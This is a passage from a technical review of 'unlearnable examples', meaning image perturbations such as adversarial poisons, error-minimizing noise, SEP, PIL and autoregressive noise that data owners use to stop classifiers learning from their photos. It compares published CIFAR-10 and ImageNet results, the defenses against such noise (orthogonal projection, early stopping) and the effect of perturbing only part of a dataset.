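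| 8/255 | 6.25 | 7.25 | 36.63 | 1.45 |

At the usual bound of 8/255, both versions left CIFAR-10 accuracy below random guessing. Four other networks trained on the untargeted poisons reached between 6% and 11%. Fowl and colleagues also compared their untargeted poisons with earlier methods at the same bound, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.52 |
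| TensorClog | 84.24 |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67 |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 19.85 |
| Adversarial poison | 6.25 |

Gradient alignment, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, adjusts the noise so that the gradients from perturbed images line up with those of a harmful objective. After 40 epochs on ImageNet, it left models with 37.58% accuracy, compared with 1.57% for class-targeted poisons.

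On ImageNet, the choice of objective mattered far more than the size of the noise. Class-targeted poisons at 4/255 did much more damage than untargeted ones at 8/255. Fowl and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how the attack spreads images over the wrong classes. An untargeted attack pushes each image towards whichever wrong class raises the loss, so even with 1,000 classes, many images can end up in the same few. If photographs from 300 classes all receive noise that looks like "ostrich" to the surrogate, the ostrich pattern appears under 300 different labels, and learning it does little to help a network predict the right one. A class-targeted attack that permutes the classes pairs each pattern with exactly one label, so the pattern predicts that label perfectly.

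They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it by varying how concentrated an attack was. It does fit their observation that some untargeted poisons worked much less well than others, depending on the random starting point of the noise. They think the starting point affects which wrong class each image moves towards. The untargeted results in the tables come from one of their better datasets. An owner who can train a test network on each candidate may reasonably pick the best, but one who perturbs images only once should not count on 6.25%. Class-targeted poisons are the safer choice, since they were more stable and lost only one percentage point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

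### The dispute over the number of steps

Huang and colleagues computed error-maximizing noise with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, using a ResNet-18 already trained on clean data. When each image had its own noise (sample-wise noise), a network trained on the images was robust to it. They plotted this result as a curve without reporting a number, and concluded that their error-minimizing noise was the only sample-wise noise that made images unlearnable.

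The usual explanation for the conflict, given by Liu and colleagues, is that 20 steps are too few and 250 are enough. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, examined the question with class-targeted poisons made with Fowl and colleagues' published code. They recorded the network's highest clean test accuracy during training and its final accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255.

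| Steps | Final accuracy (Fowl and colleagues) | Final accuracy (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Highest accuracy during training (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.35 | – | – |
| 10 | – | 61.84 | 83.43 |
| 50 | 16.53 | – | – |
| 100 | 9.87 | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| 250 | 6.25 | 8.15 | 57.30 |

Final accuracy falls steeply as the number of steps increases. At 50 steps, adversarial poisons already reduced accuracy to slightly below the 19.93% left by the sample-wise error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues. The table has no result for 20 steps, but if the trend holds across the two sets of experiments, accuracy should be between 17% and 62%. That would still be a large drop from 95%, so the number of steps may not explain the whole disagreement.

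The difference in effort was also larger than 20 steps against 250. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fowl and colleagues ran the 250 steps eight times, for a total of 2,000 steps per image.

Some other differences between the experiments matter less. Fowl and colleagues randomly altered the images while computing the noise, as is common in training. With a slightly different optimizer, leaving out these alterations raised accuracy only from 6.17% to 6.96%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made their 10-step and 100-step poisons with a ResNet-50 surrogate and their 250-step poisons with a ResNet-18, so the surrogate changed along with the number of steps. But when Fowl and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate with 250 steps, accuracy was still only 9.71%, so the surrogate cannot explain the 61.84% at 10 steps. Huang and colleagues also trained for 60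 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.025 and fell smoothly, while Fowl and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and lowered the rate in three drops. The effect of these different schedules is unknown.

When researchers measure accuracy makes a bigger difference. With the 250-step poison, the network of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 57.30% at epoch 8 and then declined to 8.15%. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, accuracy peaked at only 33.77% but ended at 32.83%, far higher than with the adversarial poison. Across 25 kinds of poison, peak accuracy was lower for those that the network learned sooner, as judged by when its training loss first fell below 0.5. Adversarial poisons are hard to fit at first, which probably gives a network time to learn some ordinary features of cats and ships before it learns to use the noise.

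A trainer can exploit this peak only by knowing when to stop training. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out images from the released data mostly stayed close to training accuracy, so testing on such images would not reveal that training should stop at epoch 8.

Huang and colleagues were therefore probably right about the noise they tested, but wrong to generalize from it to all sample-wise error-maximizing noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues confirmed that 250 steps produce a strong poison. They call their 8.15% accuracy slightly worse than the original 6.25%, but the 6.25% came from the untargeted version. The class-targeted version left 7.25%, so the replication is closer than they suggest. The claim that error-minimizing noise protects better still has some support if the trainer has clean validation images.

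Changing the step count also changes how well the attack works. The 10-step images fooled a separately trained ResNet-18 only 14% of the time, compared with 96% for the 250-step images, so they were hardly adversarial. Images made with ten steps of a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, fooled it 38% of the time and left a final accuracy of 25.27%.

Images that fool networks don't always make good poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried an attack that shifts colors, slightly warps the image and adds pixel noise. Its images fooled four networks 91% of the time on average, about as often as the 250-step images did. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 80% accuracy on clean images, even though the attack was not limited by the 8/255 bound.

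### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues attribute the success of their poisons to patterns in the noise. Earlier research on adversarial examples had found that photographs contain patterns that are useful for recognizing a class but that tiny changes can alter. When the owner perturbs a picture of a cat towards "frog", the noise adds frog patterns of this kind. A network trained on such pictures learns that these patterns mean "cat", and later labels ordinary frogs as cats. On this account, training on adversarial poisons resembles training on mislabeled images.

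In one of several checks of this account, a ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals. The network had learned a rule that worked well on the released data but failed once the noise was gone. This rules out the simpler explanation that networks cannot train on such images at all, which was the idea behind TensorClog and error-minimizing noise.

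With class-targeted poisons, the network's errors also depended on which target classes the owner had chosen. If the owner had perturbed images of one class towards a second, the network tended to give clean images of the second class the label of the first. Under the i + 3 rule, for example, it tended to label clean frogs "cat" and clean trucks "frog". There would be no reason for this pattern if the poisons had merely damaged what the network learned.

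In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues kept the perturbed images but replaced each true label with the class that the surrogate assigned to the image. For example, a perturbed cat that the surrogate classified as a frog was labeled "frog". A ResNet-18 trained on these apparently wrong labels reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 6.25% when trained on the true labels. Using the surrogate's full list of class probabilities as the label gave 75.69%. Random noise of the same size does little harm, so moving images away from natural photographs does not by itself explain the damage.

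The relabeling result could also be explained by the surrogate's clean training, since its predictions might pass on information about CIFAR-10 regardless of the images. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate assign CIFAR-10 labels to photographs of house numbers and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. This is three times the guessing rate, so the labels alone evidently carry some information, but most of the recovery depends on the perturbed images.

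Another version of the experiment removed every photograph of a cat. Each remaining image had noise targeting a class and was labeled as that class, so the only training examples labeled "cat" were pictures of something else with noise pushing them towards "cat". The trained network still recognized ordinary cats. It failed on ordinary frogs, because the removed cat photographs were the ones with noise targeting "frog" and the label "frog". It tended to call frogs "truck", the label given to the frog photographs, so it had learned from the visible frogs as well as from the noise.

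The surrogate's features matter too. Fowl and colleagues repeated the attack on a surrogate that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network rely less on patterns that small perturbations can disrupt. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting poisons still reached 81.79% accuracy. Their account predicts this, since such a surrogate has few of these patterns to pass on. The result could also mean that the attack fails more often against a network trained to resist it.

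Fowl and colleagues argue that a trainer could not counter the poison by relabeling the images, because relabeling requires the surrogate, and training an equivalent network requires the clean data. This argument is convincing for untargeted poisons, where the wrong class varies from image to image. With class-targeted poisons, the wrong class depends only on the true class, so correcting the labels only requires renaming the network's outputs. A trainer with a few clean labeled images of each class could infer the permutation from the network's mistakes and reverse it. This would restore more accuracy if the mistakes were more consistent. Chen and colleagues found that networks trained on their own class-targeted poisons followed the permutation but also tended to put clean images into one fixed class, an error that renaming cannot undo.

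Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that wrong-class features are only part of the explanation. They left five CIFAR-10 classes clean and perturbed images of the other five towards the clean classes. The trained network did well on the clean classes but assigned all unperturbed test images of the other five to the clean classes. Chen and colleagues conclude that, to the network, unperturbed images from different classes resemble each other more than they resemble perturbed images. The network may thus have learned to recognize the presence of noise as well as the class the noise imitates.

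Liu and colleagues also included adversarial poisons in their test of sensitivity to small changes. With class-targeted images in half of the training set, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by an extra 25 percentage points, the largest difference among the eight methods they compared and nearly twice that for error-minimizing noise. The smallest, just under 10 points, was for Chen and colleagues' method, which produces stronger poisons of the same kind. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore a poor measure of a poison's strength.

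### Self-ensemble protection

Chen and colleagues' method, self-ensemble protection (SEP), changes the surrogate. A single finished network has its own weaknesses, and the owner doesn't know which network the trainer will use. Attacking many networks would help, but the owner would have to train them all. Chen and colleagues instead train one ResNet-18 for 120 epochs and save copies during training, by default 15 copies, one every eight epochs. They then look for noise that makes all the copies misclassify the images.

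This only works if the copies, which are successive versions of the same network, differ enough. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from different copies for the same image were almost at right angles. In this respect, the copies were about as diverse as networks with entirely different architectures.

SEP also changes the objective. Instead of lowering the loss on the wrong label, it moves the image's features, meaning the outputs of the network's second-to-last stage, towards the average features of the wrong class. With hₖ for the features in copy k and cₖ for the class average in that copy, each noise step follows the gradient

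$$\sum_{k}\nabla_x\big\|h_k(x)-c_k(g(y))\big\|^2.$$

A well-trained network's features for images of one class lie close together, so their average is a good summary of what the network has learned to detect in that class. A further refinement, variance reduction, takes several trial steps with randomly chosen copies before each real step, so that the noise works better across all the copies.

Chen and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. They kept the total computation about equal for all methods except the conventional ensemble, which required training 30 networks. To do this, they cut the runs per image for adversarial poisons from eight to four. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent.

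| Method | Networks trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poison | 1 | 41.35 |
| Conventional ensemble | 30 | 16.32 |
| SEP, saved copies only | 1 | 19.92 |
| SEP with feature averages | 1 | 16.91 |
| SEP with feature averages and variance reduction | 1 | 14.68 |

Most of the improvement came from using several copies of the surrogate. For a dataset owner with a fixed amount of compute, spreading the noise steps over different copies evidently works much better than taking more steps against one. Increasing the number of copies from 30 to 120 did not reliably improve results further.

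At a perturbation bound of 8/255, SEP had little room to improve on adversarial poisons. It left a ResNet-18 with 4.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.25% for adversarial poisons, and 2.65% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.49%. Both CIFAR-10 figures are below the 10% expected from random guessing, so neither network would be useful as it stands. SEP's advantage is more useful at the smaller bound, because the dataset's owner can choose either stronger protection at the same level of noise or similar protection with noise that is harder to see.

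Chen and colleagues also report 0.00% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but they perturbed only ten of the classes and measured accuracy on those ten. Their result is therefore not comparable to the 1.45% that Fowl and colleagues got after perturbing all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### How the ranking changed in 2026

Liu and colleagues reran these methods in 2026 alongside PIL, their method based on a linear classifier. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once without data augmentation and once with the usual random flips and crops. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent and the time each method took to perturb the training set.

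| Method | No augmentation | Flips and crops | Time to make the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 83.93 | 91.45 | – |
| Error-minimizing noise | 21.43 | 24.82 | 27.5 minutes |
| Class-targeted poison | 35.90 | 19.11 | 11.2 hours |
| SEP | 28.43 | 8.94 | 7.4 hours |
| PIL | 14.70 | 12.87 | 41 seconds |

With flips and crops, SEP still gave the lowest accuracy, but the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues were less effective than PIL. Accuracy with their poisons was 19.11%, well above the original 7.25%. The reruns used a different learning-rate schedule and reached a lower accuracy on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the training rather than the poisons.

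Without augmentation, the order changed again, with PIL doing best and both kinds of adversarial poison doing worse than error-minimizing noise. This is surprising because trainers usually augment images to help a network generalize, but here augmentation made the poisons more effective. Since most trainers use flips and crops, the second column is the better guide to ordinary practice.

Liu and colleagues also score the methods differently, treating the accuracy closest to 10% as the best result instead of the lowest accuracy. They have good reason to, because a trainer with a few clean images might be able to exploit a model's systematic mistakes. By that standard, the fall from 6.25% to 4.73% at 8/255 would not count as progress. SEP would still beat PIL under flips and crops by less than two percentage points, but its noise took about 660 times as long to make.

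## Choosing one perturbation per class or one per image

After choosing a method, the dataset's owner must choose between one perturbation per class (class-wise noise) and one per image (sample-wise noise). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, class-wise noise needs ten perturbations and sample-wise noise needs 50,000. Error-minimizing, adversarial and random noise all exist in both forms.

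Huang and colleagues note that class-wise noise is more efficient to generate than per-image noise, and the owner can reuse a class's pattern on new photographs of that class without computing anything new.

Class-wise noise also protected better in their experiments, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 reached 3.95% accuracy with class-wise noise and 14.81% with sample-wise noise. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports 14.49% accuracy with class-wise noise and 24.56% with sample-wise noise after training on the published CIFAR-10 perturbations. This advantage holds for error-minimizing noise but not for every method, since sample-wise adversarial poisons leave accuracy below 10%.

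### Random noise shared by a class

Class-wise noise works even if the owner just draws one random pattern for each class. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) report that a ResNet-18 reaches about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such noise, compared with about 90% when each image has its own random noise of the same size. A fixed pattern in all 5,000 cat photographs predicts "cat" perfectly, whereas noise drawn separately for each image carries no information about the label.

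The pattern can be very simple. In one test in the 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided the image into four squares and randomly shifted the red, green and blue values in each square up or down by 8 levels. Twelve binary choices define the noise for a whole class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 10.32% accuracy.

But networks take a while to learn random patterns. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise random noise lowered accuracy mostly after about the 15th epoch, so a trainer who stops there can still get a useful model. As with adversarial poisons, the trainer needs some clean images to know when to stop. They also tested class-wise adversarial noise, made by searching for one perturbation that fools a network on many images. Accuracy with that noise peaked at 50% before it fell. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy stayed low throughout training, which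 is the main reason to compute a class-wise pattern instead of drawing it at random.

### Removing a shared perturbation

A trainer can expose class-wise noise by averaging images, because every image in a class carries the same pattern. If the trainer averages 5,000 photographs of one class, independent noise of plus or minus 8 levels shrinks to about 0.1 level, but a shared pattern keeps its full strength and shows up on top of the blurry average photograph. For this reason, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued in 2022 that class-wise noise should be easy to remove, and worked on sample-wise noise instead.

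Simply subtracting each class's average image doesn't work, though. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it on two CIFAR-10 datasets, one with patches of uniform color as noise and one with the same single pixel altered in every image of a class. Accuracy after subtraction was only 13.05% and 12.62%, respectively. Subtraction cancels the noise, but it also subtracts the average cat image from every cat photograph, which creates a new pattern shared by the whole class. The trainer can't do the same to a test image, because its class is unknown.

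Their own method, orthogonal projection, treats every image the same way regardless of its label:

1. Train a linear classifier on the pixel values of the released images. For CIFAR-10, its weights W form a table with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Compute the QR decomposition W = QR. The ten columns of Q cover the same directions as those of W, but each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to one another.
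3. Remove from each image x whatever lies along those ten directions:

$$x_r = x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

4. Train the final network on the resulting images.

This works because a pattern shared by a whole class is the easiest thing for a linear classifier to use, so the columns of W come to resemble the noise. In an invented two-pixel example of the third step, the noise lies along the direction q = (0.6, 0.8) and the clean image is (0.5, 0.3). The image's component along q is 0.54, and removing it leaves (0.176, −0.132). Adding noise of 0.05q changes the image to (0.53, 0.34) and the component to 0.59, but removing that component leaves (0.176, −0.132) again. The step removes the noise and also everything the clean image contained along q.

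Training the linear classifier adds little computation, since it needs only 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that training it for longer often made the result worse, perhaps because the classifier overfitted. The table gives the clean test accuracy of their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. NTGA computes noise using a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

| Training data | Form of the noise | Without projection | With projection |
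|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Random noise | Class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 |
| Four colored squares | Class-wise | 10.32 | 86.87 |
| Error-minimizing noise | Class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| Error-minimizing noise | Sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| NTGA | Sample-wise | 40.78 | 82.21 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | Sample-wise | 26.86 | 25.83 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | Sample-wise | 7.96 | 14.74 |

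Projection removed the protection from class-wise error-minimizing noise, bringing accuracy to within 0.2 points of the accuracy for clean images after the same projection. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise kept some of its effect, and adversarial poisons kept nearly all of theirs. With adversarial poisons, the linear classifier learned weights much like those it learns from clean images, so projection removed ordinary class features and left the noise in place.

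Making a separate perturbation for each image does not guarantee resistance to projection. Projection worked well against NTGA, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that it raised accuracy from 12.04% to 86.96% for GUE, the game-based method.

Projection does much more damage when there are many classes, because it removes one direction per class. On CIFAR-100, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it cut accuracy after training on clean images from 74.14% to 26.78%. With class-wise error-minimizing noise, it raised accuracy from 1.72% to 41.83%, so the projected noisy images trained a better network than the projected clean ones. The linear classifier had probably relied on the noise, so projection removed less of the photographs. The researchers expect projection to do less damage to high-resolution images, which have tens of thousands of dimensions.

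### Linear separability

Perturbations are linearly separable if a linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone. Class-wise noise nearly always has this property. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations from every method they examined, including sample-wise ones, were almost perfectly linearly separable. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Yu's team concluded that such noise works by giving the network a linear shortcut to the label, and suggested that the noise must be separable to work.

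If that is right, an owner can make separable noise directly and skip the surrogate network. Yu and colleagues did this with patches of uniform color that are nearly identical for all images in a class. Liu and colleagues made such noise for CIFAR-10 in 2.5 seconds. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images with flips and crops, it reached 23.92% accuracy, about the same as with error-minimizing noise.

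To check the claim on newer methods, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its perturbed version and trained a linear classifier on the differences. It fitted the labels perfectly or nearly so for almost every kind of perturbation. They suggest that separable noise is just an easy solution for an optimizer to find. The exception was autoregressive noise, for which the classifier got only 39.58% of the training labels right, compared with 53.88% for the clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise reached a test accuracy of just 13.77%, so a perturbation does not have to be linearly separable to work.

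### Autoregressive perturbations

Autoregressive noise comes from a fixed rule that computes each value from earlier ones:

$$z_t=\beta_1z_{t-1}+\beta_2z_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_pz_{t-p}.$$

The method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needs no surrogate network and no other images from the dataset. For each class and each color channel, the owner draws random coefficients β, scales them to sum to 1, and rejects any set that behaves too much like an earlier one. To make the noise for an image, the owner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a 3-by-3 window across the rest, computing the ninth value from the other eight. The owner then discards the random rows and columns and scales the noise.

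The scaling uses a different bound, fixing the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) at 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, each value then typically changes by about 4.6 levels, though single values can change by more than 8.

The noise for images of the same class follows the same rule, but the patterns differ because each starts from different random numbers. A network can still recognize the class, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the rule for "cat" is that each value is the average of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 8 gives 6, 7, 6.5, and starting from 2 and −2 gives 0, −1, −0.5. For any three neighboring values in "cat" noise, the average of the first two minus the third is always 0. Another rule might produce the values 4, 8, 10, for which the same calculation gives −4.

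This calculation applies a small filter at every position, as a convolutional layer does. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly.

The example also suggests why a linear classifier fails. Reversing the signs of the starting numbers reverses every sign in the pattern, so "cat" noise can be 4, 8, 6, 7 or −4, −8, −6, −7. If the first pattern raises a linear classifier's score for "cat", the second must lower it by the same amount.

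Deep networks do learn the link between this noise and the label. When Liu and colleagues moved autoregressive perturbations onto other images, their network predicted the label that belonged to the noise 99.52% of the time. The noise's inventors call it fast to generate, but Liu and colleagues needed more than four hours to generate it for CIFAR-10, compared with 27.5 minutes for error-minimizing noise.

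How well it resists projection is also unclear. In 2023 tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, projection only changed accuracy from 13.77% to 13.03%. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, projection raised accuracy to 84.69%. The two descriptions don't explain such a large difference, so an owner should not rely on the first result.

### Separability or mutual information?

Even if separability isn't necessary, more separable noise might still tend to be stronger. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* tests this on nine methods and compares separability with the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for their perturbed versions. Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so the researchers project the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimate it for each pair from histograms, and average the results. They then record how far this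 average falls below the value for a network trained on clean data.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordered from strongest method to weakest. The separability columns show how many training labels a linear classifier fitted, first from the noise alone and then from the perturbed images.

| Method | Clean test accuracy (%) | Separability of the noise (%) | Separability of the images (%) | Drop in mutual information |
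|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-UE (the study's own method) | 9.95 | 99.89 | 99.91 | 0.215 |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21 | 86.53 | 56.96 | 0.125 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11.25 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.103 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 98.92 | 99.63 | 0.123 |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 14.78 | 96.66 | 83.01 | 0.138 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41 | 42.09 | 48.13 | 0.150 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94 | 92.97 | 81.46 | 0.083 |
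| NTGA | 23.11 | 99.94 | 95.02 | 0.100 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17 | 99.32 | 99.37 | 0.072 |

The study compares these rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A method's strength had a correlation of 0.03 with the separability of the noise, 0.28 with the separability of the images, and 0.78 with the drop in mutual information.

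The later study describes adversarial poisons as poorly separable, almost like clean data, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported 100% in 2023. Most of this conflict arises because the 100% is for the noise alone. For perturbed images, the 2023 figure is 62.40%, not far from the later study's 56.96%. The studies still differ on the noise, with 100% in 2023 and 86.53% in the later study. The later classifier also fitted fewer clean images (47.99% against 53.88%), so its training was probably less thorough. The poisons may also have differed.

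Replacing this one figure, 86.53%, with 100% raises the correlation for the noise from 0.03 to 0.41. Seven of the nine methods score above 92%, so small differences in how well the classifier fits can reorder them. Separability is a poor way to rank these methods because nearly all of them have it, but it is more closely related to strength than the study's correlation of 0.03 suggests.

The result for mutual information is also weaker than it looks, because the 0.78 correlation includes random sample-wise noise as a tenth method, and random noise comes last on both measures. Without it, the correlation is 0.70. Also removing MI-UE, which the researchers designed to lower mutual information, reduces it to 0.57. Eight or nine methods are too few to establish whether the two measures are correlated.

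Mutual information is also measured on a network that has already trained on the perturbed images. If that network classifies perturbed images correctly and clean ones wrongly, its features for the two must differ, so some correlation between mutual information and accuracy on clean images is almost unavoidable. The study's theoretical argument doesn't remove this doubt, because it shows only that an upper limit on the clean-image error rises as mutual information falls. The error itself can stay low when the limit rises.

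Penalizing mutual information directly gives better evidence. When the researchers added this penalty, accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% for error-minimizing noise and from 11.21% to 10.01% for adversarial poisons. MI-UE reaches a similar result by making the features of perturbed images from the same class more alike, which the researchers prove limits the mutual information under certain assumptions.

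The study also tested the shortcut explanation by training linear classifiers on the perturbed images. If a linear shortcut were the whole explanation, these classifiers should lose the most accuracy. With MI-UE, a linear classifier's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 39.13% to 36.60%, while ResNet-18's fell from 94.45% to 9.95%. A linear shortcut evidently does far more harm to a network that could have learned much more than a linear classifier from clean data.

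### Noise made with a linear classifier alone

PIL, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a linear classifier as its only surrogate and deliberately makes its noise linearly separable by class. The noise is sample-wise, but the objective suggests that much of it is common to a whole class. The main term makes the label predictable from the noise alone. Because this term doesn't include the image, it pulls the noise for all images of a class towards the same pattern. Only the second term, which hides the image's own content from the linear classifier, depends on the individual image.

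The classifier needs training first because of that second term. A classifier with random weights has not learned what cats or ships look like, so the noise cannot hide those features from it. Liu and colleagues confirmed that PIL protects better with a trained classifier.

Because the owner subtracts this noise from the image, a released cat photograph contains the reverse of the pattern that the linear classifier associates with cats. Networks still learn to predict labels from these reversed patterns. When Liu and colleagues applied randomly chosen perturbations to clean test images, the network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time.

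PIL reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77%, about half the figure for colored patches, although linear classifiers can predict the label from either kind of noise. Making the label easy to predict is therefore not enough to make noise strong. It may also make the noise easier to remove, so orthogonal projection is an obvious test for PIL.

### Which form suits which owner

Class-wise noise suits an owner who has little computing power, keeps adding new pictures, and expects the trainer to take no countermeasures. The woman who posts portraits of herself, for example, could add the same pattern to every picture, since they all belong to one class in a face recognizer. She should use an optimized pattern, because a trainer can get around a random one by stopping training early.

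Sample-wise noise is the better choice for data valuable enough that someone will try to remove the protection. Anyone with the released images and their labels can run projection. Of the methods tested against projection, class-targeted adversarial poisons are a strong option for an owner who has clean data and several hours of computing time. MI-UE also held up well, with 19.29% accuracy after projection. An owner without a GPU can make PIL or autoregressive noise, but has less reason to expect it to survive.

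For either kind of perturbation, projection takes little more computation than training a linear classifier. The owner can run it on the protected images before publishing them, train a network on the projected images, and measure the network's accuracy on held-out clean images.

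## Perturbing only a fraction of the training set

In nearly every experiment so far, every training image was perturbed, but an owner rarely has that much control over the training set. A company that collects portraits from the web will get most of them from people who have never heard of unlearnable examples, and it may have copies of an owner's images from before she began perturbing them. The protected share, the fraction of the training set that is perturbed, is then well below 100%.

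Researchers usually simulate this by perturbing a random part of a benchmark dataset, so every class keeps some clean examples. Perturbing all the images of one class or one person gives different results.

### How fast accuracy returns

Huang and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with images carrying error-minimizing noise and trained a ResNet-18 on each mix. For the clean-only baseline, they trained a network on just the clean part. The table shows clean test accuracy in percent.

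| Protected share | Clean images left | Mix, sample-wise noise | Mix, class-wise noise | Clean-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95 | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 94.38 | 94.24 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 30,000 | 93.10 | 92.99 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 91.90 | 91.10 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 86.85 | 87.23 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 19.93 | 16.42 | – |

Perturbing 80% of the images lowers the trained model's accuracy by about 8 points, and perturbing the remaining 20% lowers it by another 67. Class-wise noise is stronger than sample-wise noise when it covers every image, but it loses this advantage when some images are left clean. With 80% of the images perturbed, class-wise noise leaves accuracy slightly higher than sample-wise noise does.

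Even the 8-point drop comes from the trainer having fewer useful images as the protected share grows, not from damage done by the noise. At every share, the network trained on the mix does better than the network trained on the clean part alone.

Huang and colleagues trained networks separately on the two parts of the 80% mix. The 40,000 protected images were still unlearnable, while the 10,000 clean images alone gave almost the same accuracy as the full mix. They argue that high accuracy on a mixed dataset may therefore not mean the noise failed, though whether an owner should agree depends on what she wanted the noise to do.

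### Harming the model or adding nothing to it

Adding error-minimizing noise to a random subset of the training images fails to spoil the trainer's model, since 10,000 clean images are enough to bring accuracy back to 87%.

She might instead want her images to be of no use to the trainer, as if she had never published them. The clean-only baseline is the right comparison for this aim, and the noise comes much closer to achieving it. At an 80% share, the protected images raise accuracy from 84.30% to 86.85%, a gain of 2.55 points. The same 40,000 images without noise would raise it to 94.95%, a gain of 10.65 points. Dividing one gain by the other gives the fraction of the images' value that still reaches the trainer:

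$$\text{leakage}=\frac{A_{\text{mix}}-A_{\text{clean only}}}{A_{\text{all clean}}-A_{\text{clean only}}}=\frac{86.85-84.30}{94.95-84.30}\approx 0.24.$$

Here A stands for clean test accuracy. A leakage of 0 means that the protected images are worthless to the trainer, and 1 means that the noise has no effect. A negative value means that the images do harm. Huang and colleagues do not compute this ratio, but their figures give it for every share:

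| Protected share | Gain if the images were clean (points) | Leakage, sample-wise | Leakage, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 53% | 41% |
| 40% | 2.39 | 23% | 18% |
| 60% | 5.18 | 41% | 26% |
| 80% | 10.65 | 24% | 28% |

The top rows are unreliable because the possible gain is small. At a 20% share, a difference of 0.3 points between two training runs would change the leakage by 25 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues give no error ranges. The 80% row is the most informative, and it doesn't support their statement that partly protected data "will not contribute to model training", since the protected data still provides about a quarter of its value.

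The gain looks smaller when expressed as a number of images. Accuracy is 84.30% with 10,000 clean images and 89.77% with 20,000, so linear interpolation puts 86.85% at about 14,700. The 40,000 protected images therefore improved accuracy by at most as much as about 4,700 additional clean ones would, or one clean image for every nine protected ones. With 60% of the images protected, the same calculation gives about one for every four.

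Some of this gain may come from extra training steps rather than from the content of the protected images. If both networks train for the same number of epochs, the one trained on the 80% mix takes five times as many weight updates as the one trained on the clean part alone. A fair clean-only baseline should also include a run with as many updates as the network trained on the mix.

For someone who owns a small part of a large dataset, how much they could gain from adding noise matters more than the leakage. At a 20% share, publishing 10,000 clean images instead of withholding them would raise the trainer's accuracy by only 1.2 points, so noise that worked perfectly would lower it by only that much.

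### Adversarial poisons in a mixed dataset

Fowl and colleagues ran the same kind of test with adversarial poisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They count poisons in a mix as effective if adding them to the clean data does not significantly raise accuracy. This is a much easier target than the single-digit accuracy they reached by poisoning all of CIFAR-10. Accuracies are again in percent.

| Protected share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, mix | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, mix |
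|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |

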